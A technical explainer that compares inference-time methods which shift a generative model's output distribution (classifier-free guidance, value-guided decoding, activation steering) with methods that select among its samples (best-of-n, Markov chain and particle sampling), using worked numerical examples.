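# Shifting a generative model's output distribution versus selecting among its samples

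## Two ways to change what a generative model returns

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other data by drawing random samples from a probability distribution learned from examples. Large language models and image diffusion models are the best-known kinds. Because the output is random, the same prompt can give a good result on one run and a poor one on the next. Developers have two ways to get better outputs from a finished model without retraining it.

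Shifting methods change the probabilities from which the sampler draws. They rewrite the prompt, alter the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes between input and output), or adjust each step of generation, which is called guidance. Selection methods leave those probabilities unchanged, draw several outputs for the same prompt, called candidates, and use a score to keep, reject or reweight them. The simplest selection method, best-of-n, draws n candidates and returns the one with the highest score.

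### The base distribution

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The sampler draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. Sampling token by token therefore draws from a distribution over complete sequences, as Karan and Du (2025) explain in *Reasoning with Sampling*. That distribution is too large to write out in full, but anyone who can see the token probabilities can compute the probability of any one answer.

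A diffusion model defines a distribution over whole outputs in a different way. *Diffusion Models* (2025), a mathematical introduction, describes two coupled processes. The forward process adds Gaussian noise to a training image in many small steps, until the image is almost pure noise. The reverse process uses a neural network that learns to undo those steps. To make a new image, the sampler starts from fresh noise and applies the denoising steps, usually adding a little randomness at each one. The probability of a particular final image is an integral over every sequence of noisier images that could have led to it, so it is much harder to compute than the probability of a sentence. Some samplers add no randomness after the starting noise. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) treats the few-step image generators it aims to improve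 this way, with each starting noise determining a single image.

In both cases, the base distribution gives the probability that the unmodified model produces each possible output for a given prompt. It covers whole outputs, and people judge whole answers and pictures, but the model builds each output in steps. This mismatch causes much of the difficulty described below.

A mode of a base distribution is a cluster of similar outputs that together hold much of the probability. For example, pictures generated for the prompt "a bank" might form one mode of riversides and another of buildings. Coverage is how much probability the base distribution gives to good outputs. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) define it more precisely in *The Coverage Principle*. They take a reference distribution of good responses and measure the share of those responses that the model makes at least N times less likely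 than the reference does. They prove that a small share is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. A language model with finite logits gives every finite sequence some positive probability (Wahi, 2026, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*), so the practical question is whether a good answer is likely enough to turn up in a feasible number of draws.

### Rewards, and distance from the base

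Judging whether one output is better than another requires a numerical score. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) distinguish two such scores in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The proxy reward is the score a method can compute, such as the output of a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer. The true reward is the quality that the proxy is meant to measure, and usually nobody can compute it. A gap between the two need not do harm. For example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant still ranks every output correctly. Reward hacking is the harmful case, in which stronger optimization keeps raising the proxy reward while the true reward stalls or falls.

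Optimizing a flawed score is safer near the base distribution, or at least that is the usual hope, so the theory also needs a measure of how far a method has moved. The standard choice is the KL divergence. For a new distribution q and a base distribution p it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs y and the logarithm is natural. It is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of the log of how many times likelier q makes them than p did. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

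### The tilted distribution

Suppose one could pick any distribution q over outputs. A natural aim is high average reward with a penalty for moving away from the base:

J(q) = E_q[r] − (1/λ) KL(q‖p).

Here E_q[r] is the average reward r(y) when outputs come from q, and λ (lambda) sets how cheap movement is. The best q has a closed form, the tilted distribution:

t(y) = p(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z, with Z = Σ p(y) exp(λ r(y)).

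The proof takes a few lines. Taking logs of the definition gives λ r(y) = log t(y) − log p(y) + log Z. Put that into λ J(q), and the terms in log p cancel against those in the KL penalty, which leaves

λ J(q) = log Z − KL(q‖t).

Z does not depend on q, and the remaining KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when q equals t. The tilted distribution is therefore the unique optimum.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same family of solutions with a hard limit on KL divergence instead of a penalty. It also shows that any method that stays within the limit and comes close to the best achievable average reward must be close, in KL divergence, to the tilted distribution. A method that is far from the tilted distribution therefore gets less reward than it could for the same divergence from the original model.

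When λ is zero, the tilted distribution is the base distribution. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that as λ grows without bound, tilting becomes pure reward maximization among the outputs the base can produce. For values in between, tilting moves probability between reward levels, but outputs with equal reward keep the relative odds they had under the base. Several familiar targets are special cases. If the reward is the log of the probability that a classifier assigns to a label, λ = 1 gives the base distribution conditioned on that label, by Bayes' theorem. If the reward is the model's own log-probability for the whole output, tilting gives the power distribution, in which each output's base probability is raised to a power above one and renormalized.

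Z is hard to compute because it sums over every possible output, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10 to the power 470 answers of 100 tokens. Z is also the average of exp(λ r) over base samples, so it can be estimated by sampling, but rare, high-reward outputs can dominate that average, and a modest sample misses them. Even an exact value for Z would not be enough to generate from t because, as Khalaf and colleagues observe, drawing a single next token correctly requires summing over every continuation of the text so far.

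Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, show how a sampler could produce outputs that follow the tilted distribution exactly. For any unfinished output, let h be the average of exp(λ r) over the ways the base model might complete it. At each step, the sampler would multiply the base probability of each possible next step by the h of the state it leads to, then renormalize. No one has the exact h for a model of realistic size. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, cite proofs that exact tilting of diffusion models is NP-hard even for some quadratic rewards.

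Both families can be read as ways to work without the exact look-ahead h. Guidance estimates h, often using the estimate's gradient to adjust each step. Selection scores the base model's finished outputs, which fits the goal stated in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) of sampling approximately from the tilted distribution using only base samples and reward evaluations.

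The reading fits some methods better than others. Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution for long outputs, but only for a toy model with independent tokens and a reward that adds up token by token. The reading fits prompts even less well. Wahi uses a tilt of limited strength as a stand-in for prompting in a numerical illustration, but says that real prompts need not behave that way.

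### Three answers

To see how similar the two methods can be and where they differ, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with base probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2.

| | Reward | Base | Tilted, λ = 1 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Answer C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 1.06 | 1.21 |
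| KL divergence from base | | 0 | 0.30 | 0.52 |

For the tilted column, multiply the base probabilities by 1, e and e². That gives 0.600, 0.815 and 0.739, which sum to Z = 2.154, and dividing by Z gives the entries. For best-of-4, answer A comes back only if all four draws are A, which has probability 0.6⁴ = 0.13. Answer C comes back unless all four draws miss it, which has probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34. Answer B takes the rest. (The same differences of powers work for any list of distinct scores.)

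Both methods raise the top answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.34, but best-of-4 shifts far more probability from A to B than tilting does. Best-of-4 also has a slightly higher KL divergence than its average reward of 1.21 requires. A tilt with λ of about 1.25 reaches the same average at a divergence of 0.47, compared with 0.52 for best-of-4.

The shapes differ because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If the reward of C rises from 2 to 10, the best-of-4 column does not change, but the tilted distribution at λ = 1 then puts more than 99.9 percent of its probability on C.

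### Where the line runs

Both families change the distribution of what the user receives. In the table, a user who receives only the winner of each best-of-4 round is sampling from 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34 rather than from the model's own distribution. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey by Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), accordingly attaches a "generation distribution" to every procedure that returns text. Selection can remain random even when n is large. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) measured how often best-of-64 answered each of 500 hard mathematics questions correctly. On about 175 of them the success probability was between 0.1 and 0.9, so whether the returned answer was correct still depended substantially on chance.

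The two families intervene at different points. Selection methods draw samples from the base distribution and then score or compare them, so best-of-1 is the same as the base model. Shifting methods change the prompt, the activations or the step probabilities used to generate each sample, so even a single draw follows a different distribution.

The point of intervention largely settles what access a method needs.

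| Method | What it needs | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimization | The input text, plus scored outputs during the search | Shifting |
| Activation steering | The model's internal activations | Shifting |
| Guidance, language models | Logits at every token | Shifting |
| Guidance, diffusion models | Every denoising step, often with a reward gradient | Shifting |
| Best-of-n and reranking | Finished outputs and a scorer | Selection |
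| Markov chain sampling | Regenerated outputs and their relative weights under the target | Selection, border case |
| Particle sampling | Partial outputs to score, copy and drop | Selection, border case |

Fine-tuning, which needs access to the model's weights, falls outside both families. The remaining methods cannot be sorted into the two families by access alone or by timing alone. Prompt optimization and best-of-n both work on a model available only through a text interface, whereas some decoding methods need logits that such interfaces may withhold, as *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) notes. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups methods by whether they act before, during or after decoding, and the group that acts during decoding includes both activation steering and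 a tree search built on best-of-n.

Markov chain and particle methods fall near the boundary between shifting the distribution and selecting among samples because they select while generation is still under way. Karan and Du's Markov chain sampler picks a random position in a finished answer, regenerates everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version by a rule that depends only on the ratio of the two versions' weights. Z appears in both weights and cancels in the ratio, which is a major advantage of the method.

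Particle sampling builds several partial outputs, called particles, in parallel. After each step, it weights each particle by an estimate of how promising it is, then copies those with high weights and drops those with low weights. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) notes that the classical version is exact only if there are infinitely many particles and the estimates are exact.

Both methods count as selection when the base model generates the new material, because without the accepting or resampling step they would return only base samples. Karan and Du's rule, however, allows almost any model at any temperature to generate the proposals. If the proposals come from a shifted distribution, the method combines shifting with selection.

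Low-temperature sampling belongs to the other category, although people often confuse it with sampling from the power distribution. It sharpens each next-token distribution separately. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a follow-up to Karan and Du's paper with the same main title, explains that the power distribution sharpens complete traces and normalizes once over all of them.

In the three-answer case, tilting and best-of-4 tie on how often they return the best answer, so that figure cannot decide between them. Four yardsticks can:

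- Diversity is how varied the outputs remain when the same prompt runs many times.
- Calibration is how well the probabilities a system states or implies agree with how often things are true or occur.
- Compute is how much model and scorer work each returned output costs.
- Reward hacking is how hard a method can push the proxy reward before the true reward stalls or falls.

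## Guidance at each generation step

The best-known form of guidance is classifier-free guidance. Almost all modern text-to-image diffusion models use it, according to *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024). Without it, even large models tend to make incoherent pictures that match the prompt poorly.

### Classifier-free guidance

At each denoising step, a diffusion model estimates which direction leads from the current noisy image toward more probable ones. This direction is the score, the gradient of log p_t(x), where p_t is the distribution of images after the forward process has added noise up to level t. Classifier-free guidance needs two scores, one given the prompt c and one without a prompt. A single network can learn to estimate both if developers replace the prompt with an empty placeholder in a random share of training examples, as the textbook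 *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes.

A guided step then has four parts:

1. Run the network on the noisy image with the prompt, which gives the conditional score s(x|c).
2. Run it again with the placeholder, which gives the unconditional score s(x).
3. Combine them as s(x) + γ [s(x|c) − s(x)].
4. Take an ordinary denoising step with the combined score.

Here γ is the guidance strength. At γ = 1 the formula returns the conditional score, so sampling is the same as without guidance. When γ is above 1, the formula extrapolates past the conditional score, away from the unconditional one.

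Guidance can greatly improve generated images. For DiT-XL/2, an image diffusion model, the textbook reports that a guidance strength of 1.5 improved the Fréchet inception distance from 9.62 to 2.27. This metric compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. But strengths above 1 also often reduce diversity and oversaturate colors, according to *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026).

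### The density it is meant to sample

The formula suggests a target. At any one noise level, the combined score is the gradient of the log of

p(x|c)^γ p(x)^(1−γ).

By Bayes' theorem, this density is proportional to p(x|c) p(c|x)^(γ−1), which is a tilted distribution with base distribution p(x|c), reward log p(c|x), and λ = γ − 1. If finished images followed this density, classifier-free guidance would be exact tilting toward images that clearly match the prompt.

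They do not follow it, because noising and tilting do not commute. To sample a target distribution, a diffusion sampler needs the score of that target after noising. Guidance instead noises the conditional and unconditional distributions separately and tilts afterward. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) derives the weight that each order gives to a noisy image x_t, relative to the unconditional model:

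- Tilt, then noise (correct): the average of p(c|x₀)^γ.
- Noise, then tilt (guidance): the average of p(c|x₀), raised to the power γ.

Both averages are taken over the clean images x₀ that x_t might turn into. Suppose γ = 3, and one noisy image is equally likely to end as a picture with p(c|x₀) = 0.9 or one with 0.1. Another noisy image always ends as a picture with 0.5. The correct weights are 0.365 and 0.125, but guidance gives both images 0.125 because it does not account for the first image's chance of ending with a high p(c|x₀). The error matters most early in sampling, when a noisy image could still become many different pictures.

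*Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance* (Moufad, Ghorbel and colleagues, 2025) identifies the term that guidance leaves out as the gradient of a Rényi divergence, a relative of KL divergence, between the finished images the model expects with and without the prompt. This term keeps samples from crowding together. In a one-dimensional example without it, guided samples collapsed onto one mode and neglected other regions with substantial probability. The term fades as the noise level falls, so the paper proposes generating an image with little or no guidance, then repeatedly adding a small amount of noise and removing it with strong guidance. This procedure beat ordinary classifier-free guidance on all the image and audio metrics used in the paper.

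Bradley and Nakkiran calculate the error exactly for a simple case. The unconditional distribution is a Gaussian with variance 2, the conditional one is a Gaussian with variance 1, and both have mean zero. The intended density has variance 2/(γ+1). With guidance, DDPM, which adds fresh noise at each step, produces a variance of (2 − 2^(2−2γ))/(2γ − 1), while DDIM, which is deterministic, produces a variance of 2^(1−γ).

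| Guidance strength | Intended variance | DDPM | DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.06 |

The two samplers give the same distribution without guidance, but with it both give too narrow a spread, and under DDIM the variance shrinks exponentially. In a second example, with two well-separated clusters, both samplers shift the mean, and DDIM produces a lopsided shape, even though the intended density is almost identical to the conditional distribution. The guidance strength γ alone therefore does not determine the output distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran report that the two samplers still tend to behave similarly on real images, but do not explain why.

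### Guidance as prediction and correction

Bradley and Nakkiran also use Langevin dynamics to explain what guidance does instead in the DDPM version. Langevin dynamics is a sampling method that repeatedly takes a small step along the score and adds a little noise. If it runs long enough, its samples follow the distribution whose score it uses.

In the limit of small steps, a DDPM step with guidance strength γ is equivalent to a predictor step followed by a corrector step. The predictor takes a DDIM denoising step for the ordinary conditional distribution. The corrector takes one Langevin step toward the tilted density at the current noise level, with strength 2γ − 1. The proof mostly consists of matching coefficients. DDPM weights the score twice as heavily as DDIM does, so half of its movement can come from the predictor and half from the corrector. If the corrector has strength γ′, the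 average coefficient on the conditional score is (1 + γ′)/2, which equals γ when γ′ = 2γ − 1.

A guidance strength of 5 thus includes a correction toward the sharper density of strength 9. The sampler never reaches that density because a single Langevin step is too short. In Bradley and Nakkiran's experiments with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, adding corrector steps tended to improve image quality, while raising γ tended to improve adherence to the prompt.

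This account does not cover DDIM, which is more common in practice. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) solve a deterministic case with several modes in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*. They model the conditional distribution as a mixture of Gaussian clusters at equal distances from a center, and the unconditional distribution as a single Gaussian at that center, with the same spread as each cluster. They use a single Gaussian because unconditional image models produce visibly poorer samples, so a coarse approximation describes these models better than a detailed mixture.

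In this solution, guidance has two effects. It multiplies both each cluster's distance from the center and the variance within each cluster by γ, which exaggerates the features that set the clusters apart. It also reweights the result toward the output that the sampler would produce if its starting noise were exactly zero. For example, if the clusters are at −3 and 3 with variance 1 and the guidance strength is 3, the centers move to −9 and 9, and the reweighting then pulls probability back inward. The intended density also peaks near −9 and 9 in this example, so the exaggeration comes from the target itself, while the pull toward the zero-noise output comes from the way guidance samples. Pfrommer and colleagues found both effects in large pretrained image models, including a limited collapse toward the zero-noise image.

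Exact samples from the intended density would not necessarily look better. Bradley and Nakkiran give two possible reasons why guidance helps. It may distort the distribution in a way that people like, or it may keep samples in regions where the network's learned scores are accurate. In a small experiment, their network learned the scores best near the largest cluster, and guidance concentrated samples there, which narrowed the gap between the learned model and an exact one. Both reasons probably apply to real models.

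### Guidance toward a reward

Classifier-free guidance optimizes only the match between output and prompt. Exact tilting toward another reward r requires h, the average of exp(λ r) over the ways the model could finish the image from its current state. Probability theorists call this the Doob h-function. Adding a multiple of the gradient of log h to each denoising step steers the image toward states where h is higher. The outputs then follow the tilted distribution, provided the noise schedule makes the finished image independent of the starting noise.

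Since h can't be computed exactly, developers usually estimate it by generating a small number k of possible completions of the current noisy image, called particles, and averaging exp(λ r) over them. They then take the gradient of the log of that average. Dandapanthula and Boffi call this the plug-in estimate and show that it is biased even when the base model is perfect and the reward is simple.

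The bias is easiest to see with one completion, where the log cancels the exponential and leaves only λ times the reward gradient. Over many small steps, the randomness averages out and the sampler follows the average gradient of the reward. Exact guidance instead follows the gradient of the log of an average of exponentials, so smaller steps remove the random error but not the bias.

Dandapanthula and Boffi compare exact tilting with one-particle guidance for a Gaussian base distribution with variance v and a reward equal to minus the squared distance from a target point a. With x = λv, exact tilting moves the mean a fraction 2x/(1+2x) of the way to a and multiplies the variance by 1/(1+2x). One-particle guidance moves the mean a fraction √(πx) e^(−x) erfi(√x) of the way to a, where erfi is the imaginary error function, and multiplies the variance by e^(−2x).

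| x | Mean moved, exact | Mean moved, plug-in | Variance kept, exact | Variance kept, plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

A fraction above 1 means that the average sample lands beyond the point where the reward is highest. Exact tilting never overshoots in this way, but plug-in guidance starts to at x of about 0.85, and its samples bunch together much too tightly. Dandapanthula and Boffi regard this as reward hacking, because pushing samples toward higher reward makes them less faithful to the base distribution. The reward here has no flaw, so a better reward model would not remove the problem.

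The benefit of adding particles grows very slowly. The distance between the k-particle and one-particle distributions grows at most in proportion to the square root of log k. Going from 8 to 64 particles takes eight times as many completions but raises that bound by only 41 percent.

The proposed fix, reward damping, costs almost nothing. For a Gaussian, the exact correction contains a divisor, 1 + 2λv_t, that the plug-in version lacks. Here v_t is the variance of the finished output given the current noisy one, or how much remains undecided. Damping puts the divisor back by replacing λ with

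λ_t = λ / (1 + 2λ v_t).

At x = 1, the strength starts at a third of λ and rises to the full value as the image takes shape. A constant reduction in λ does not have the same effect. If the reduction is large enough to produce the right variance at x = 1, the mean still moves 77 percent of the way to the target instead of 67 percent.

The schedule is exact only for a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction. For real images, v is a setting to tune. Dandapanthula and Boffi tried damping on FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter image generator, with rewards that included one for blueness. Undamped guidance turned a picture of an artist by candlelight into a flat blue image with no artist or candles. With damping, the picture was still very blue but kept the artist and the warm candlelight. Damping also matched or beat eight-particle guidance in these comparisons. The results are encouraging,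 but they come from only a handful of prompts and four images per setting.

### Why guidance misses distant modes

Damping corrects the spread within a mode, but it does not help a sample reach a better one. The exact h averages an exponential of the reward, so a high reward in a distant mode can outweigh the low probability of reaching it and pull the sample there. But a few sampled completions usually land in the mode the image is already heading for. Their gradients help improve the image locally but contain almost no information about a better mode elsewhere.

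Dandapanthula and Boffi give an extreme example. The base distribution has two equal modes, one on each side of zero, and the reward is −R for negative outputs and 0 otherwise. Exact tilting samples from the positive side with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λR)), which approaches 1 as R grows. Plug-in guidance samples from it half the time, for any finite number of particles, because the reward's gradient is zero on both sides. With a smooth reward that slopes toward the better mode, guidance did send more samples there, so it does not always fail completely. Best-of-n can make up for missed modes by drawing several starting points.

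Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, finds that other estimates of the final reward also do worst early in sampling, before the image's mode is settled. One common estimate scores a single denoised guess at the finished image, but when noise is high, that guess averages over many possible images. Another uses a value model, a network trained to predict the final reward from a noisy image. Its errors are also largest at high noise, partly because its training images differ from those the generator makes. With either estimate, one guided step early in sampling on Stable Diffusion 3.5 raised the reward less than half as much as a step near the end.

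Kim's remedy is to move one sampler step ahead, evaluate the value model on that less noisy image, and backpropagate the gradient through the generator to the current image. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this raised a learned human-preference score to 0.382, compared with 0.366 for the ordinary value model and 0.286 without reward guidance. Since that score was also the reward being optimized, the gain shows better optimization but not necessarily better pictures. Look-ahead is meant to improve the early estimate, while damping addresses the same weakness by giving that estimate less weight.

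Reward guidance can also use the form of classifier-free guidance. *RadAG* (Jeon and Kim, 2026) replaces the unconditional prediction with a deliberately worsened one. It changes the attention weights in one block of the network, which control how parts of the image and prompt influence each other, in the direction that lowers the reward, then extrapolates away from the result. Jeon and Kim prove that, for small changes, the reward of the predicted image rises by the guidance strength times the reward lost in the worsened prediction. This is still a local improvement, so it offers no obvious way to reach a distant mode.

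### Extrapolating between two prompts

Language models can use classifier-free guidance without special training, since anyone can run them with and without the prompt. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applies the extrapolation formula to next-token logits. The probability of each token becomes proportional to

p(token | prompt, text so far)^γ × p(token | text so far)^(1−γ).

The second run can also use a negative prompt that describes what to avoid. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) gives "bad quality, deformed" as an example for image generation, and notes that classifier-free guidance is not widely used for language models.

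Extrapolation can favor an unlikely token if the prompt raises its probability by a large ratio. Suppose a sensible token has probability 0.5 with the prompt and 0.4 without it, while an odd token has 0.001 and 0.00001. At γ = 3, their weights before normalization are about 0.8 and 10, so the odd token becomes much more likely than the sensible one. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) therefore adds a plausibility threshold, which masks tokens that have very low probability with the prompt. The paper acknowledges that this departs from the probabilistic interpretation of guidance but reports that it works well in practice.

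Like low-temperature sampling, guided decoding normalizes at each token instead of once over all answers. The product of the normalizing constants varies between answers, so the finished answers do not follow the intended density, even though every token follows the formula exactly.

### Value-guided decoding

To steer text toward a general reward, a decoder again needs h. Value-guided decoding reweights each candidate token by an estimate of h for the text including that token. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows why intervening at every token is attractive. Suppose a model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and a user wants strings without c. About one in 4 × 10^17 random 100-letter strings avoids c, but a decoder with the exact h never chooses c and succeeds on the first try.

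In practice, developers train a network to estimate h from the rewards of completed answers, and small errors can accumulate. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with the same toy model. In their example, the estimate is correct except that it is 10 percent too high for any string that ends in a. The decoder should choose a and b equally often, but it chooses a with probability 0.524. The difference is hard to notice over 100 letters. Over 10,000 letters, the decoder produces about 5,240 a's instead of 5,000, while chance alone would rarely move the count by more than 100. An error of at most 10 percent in the estimate therefore makes the distribution of long strings almost completely wrong.

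An estimate can also fail by being late. If a token's quality affects the estimate only one step later, every candidate for the current token gets the same value, and the decoder samples from the base distribution as if it had no guidance. Rohatgi and colleagues propose letting the decoder delete tokens as well as add them, so that it can use late information to undo an earlier choice. This turns decoding into a Markov chain.

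Errors do not build up with length if the estimate is the exact look-ahead for a slightly different reward, because its values at successive tokens are then consistent with one another. Inconsistency between steps is therefore more dangerous than a small, stable error in the reward.

### Steering only at uncertain tokens

Another way to limit the damage is to intervene less often. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, measure the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when probability is spread over many tokens and low when one token has nearly all of it. They apply value guidance only where entropy exceeds a threshold and sample from the base model everywhere else.

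Their value model is a rough substitute for h. They train it so that its average prediction over all partial versions of an answer matches a reward model's score for the complete answer. At each steered token, the decoder multiplies each candidate token's base probability by exp(βV), where V is the predicted value of the text with that candidate added and β sets the strength of the steering.

Guiding every token with a poor value signal can give worse results than no guidance. On Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, Hu and colleagues tested an older method that applies a reward model for whole answers directly to unfinished text. The method's average reward score on a set of instruction-following prompts was −9.57, compared with 1.81 for the unguided model. Guiding every token with their own value model gave an average of 4.47.

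Sparse steering did better still. Results usually peaked when the decoder steered between 20 and 80 percent of tokens, and steering more brought no gain or made answers worse. An entropy threshold of about 1.0 worked across model families and goals. The share of steered tokens varied more, because harmful requests left the models less certain and more tokens crossed the threshold. Choosing tokens by entropy also worked better than choosing them at random, by their position in the answer, or by attention patterns, so the benefit does not come only from steering fewer tokens.

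A likely explanation is that guidance can improve little at a token where the base model is already nearly certain, while errors in the value model can still do damage. Suppose the base model assigns probability 0.99 to a correct token and 0.01 to a wrong one. At β = 1, if the value model overrates the wrong token by 2 points, that token's probability rises to about 7 percent. Such errors, repeated over hundreds of routine tokens, would ruin an answer. Consistent with this, Hu and colleagues found that sparse steering tolerated a higher β than steering every token.

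Steering about 20 percent of tokens matched best-of-8 in most settings. With 20 to 40 percent of tokens steered, Qwen3 base models matched or exceeded Qwen's own instruction-tuned versions on most benchmarks. The reward model used as the judge came from the same series as the one that supplied the training scores, so the two may share some biases even though they were built on different language models.

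The results were weaker for Llama 3. Steered base models matched the instruction-trained versions on safety but remained behind on helpfulness and honesty. Hu and colleagues attribute this gap to the base models' lack of fluency, which reweighting next-token choices did not fix.

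## Activation steering and prompt optimization

In activation steering and prompt optimization, a developer edits the model's activations or its instructions, generates some text, and checks whether the text improved. These methods have no target distribution, unlike guidance, which starts from a formula for the distribution it is meant to sample, even though its outputs usually don't follow that distribution. In practice, the only way to learn what distribution an edit produces is to sample from it.

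### Building a steering vector

For each token, a language model carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from layer to layer. Each layer reads these numbers, or activations, and adds its results to them. Many concepts, styles and moods seem to correspond to directions in the space of possible activations, although *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) notes that some researchers contest this idea. If a direction does correspond to a concept, shifting the activations along it should make the model express that concept more.

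The simplest way to find such a direction is to compare averages:

1. Collect texts that show the property, such as cheerful replies, and texts that do not.
2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the second set's average activation from the first set's. The result is the steering vector, v = μ₊ − μ₋.
4. During generation, add the vector to the activation h of each new token at that layer: h′ = h + α v/‖v‖.

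The strength α sets how far the activation moves, and a negative α suppresses the property. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), a widely used version, builds the two sets from matched pairs of texts, so whatever the texts in a pair share cancels out.

The developer also has to choose a layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis et al., 2026) uses layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, all near the middle of their networks. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara et al., 2026) explains that an edit there lets the later layers work the signal into a coherent representation before the model picks a token. Because activations vary in size, Xenos and colleagues set α to a multiple of the length of each token's activation.

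The effect on the probabilities is easy to calculate if the vector is added at the end of the network. There, ignoring a final rescaling, the model computes each token's logit as the dot product of the activation with a fixed vector u for that token. Adding αv changes the logit by α u·v, which multiplies the token's probability by exp(α u·v) before renormalization. This tilts the next-token distribution at each step, with a reward that depends only on the token and not on the text so far.

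Suppose that "carrot" has probability 0.001 at every step. A vector that adds 2.5 to its logit raises the probability to 0.012, or about one carrot per 100 tokens. A vector twice as long raises it to 0.129, or about 13 carrots per 100 tokens. Doubling the length makes the text barely readable, because the vector adds the same amount to the logit at every step, however often "carrot" has already appeared.

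Adding a steering vector in the middle of the network lets the remaining layers adapt the signal to its context, so a model steered toward carrots can write sentences about them instead of just repeating the word. But there is no longer a simple formula for the output probabilities.

### Why strong steering damages the text

A network learns to process the activations that ordinary text produces. A large steering vector moves them outside this range, where the later layers haven't been trained to behave sensibly. The usual symptom is repetition. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) show SmolLM3-3B, a small language model steered toward carrots, repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot".

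One fix is norm restoration, which rescales the steered activation to its original length:

h″ = h′ · ‖h‖ / ‖h′‖.

Rescaling a steered activation to its original length keeps its size normal but doesn't necessarily preserve its content. Suppose an activation has length 10 and the steering vector is at right angles to it. If the steering vector also has length 10, the original part has length 7.1 after rescaling. If the steering vector has length 30, the original part shrinks to 3.2, and most of the information about the text so far is lost.

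Another fix, clamping, sets a limit on the concept itself. One version uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, plus a leftover error. Ideally, each feature tracks one concept. Jørgensen and Hansen use a procedure that sets the chosen feature to a fixed value α and leaves the other features and the error alone. If the feature's current value is z and its direction is d, the new activation is

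h′ = h + (α − z) d.

If the concept is already strongly active, clamping adds little to its activation or reduces it, while ordinary steering increases it further. A high α can still take the activation out of its normal range, and the best value differs between features. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore tried strengths from 100 to 575 for each feature separately.

Eshraghi and colleagues combined norm restoration, clamping and a penalty on repeated words, but fluency on Gemma-2 2B still worsened as they steered more tokens. Their solution is to choose at random, with a set probability, whether to steer each token. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering half the tokens kept more than 95 percent of the reduction in toxic language. For fear or sadness, they had to steer about 70 percent of tokens to get over 75 percent of the full effect.

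This agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that value guidance works better when applied to only a fraction of the tokens, although Eshraghi and colleagues choose which tokens to steer at random and need no value model. The best steering strength rose as the share of steered tokens fell, so steering a few tokens strongly can partly replace steering many weakly.

### Steering compared with prompting

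A developer who wants a model to mention baseball can steer it or simply ask for baseball in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that compares the two methods. The steered or prompted model answers ordinary instructions, and a judge model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 on fluency, following the instruction, and including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any scale gives zero. A model therefore can't score well by repeating "baseball" and ignoring the instruction.

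Prompting did best on two Gemma 2 models, followed by fine-tuning, while sparse autoencoders did poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that the test underestimated the autoencoders because it used poor feature labels. They matched features to concepts using tagged posts from Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites and tuned the steering strength for each feature. This brought autoencoder steering close to the fine-tuning baseline, but it still trailed prompting.

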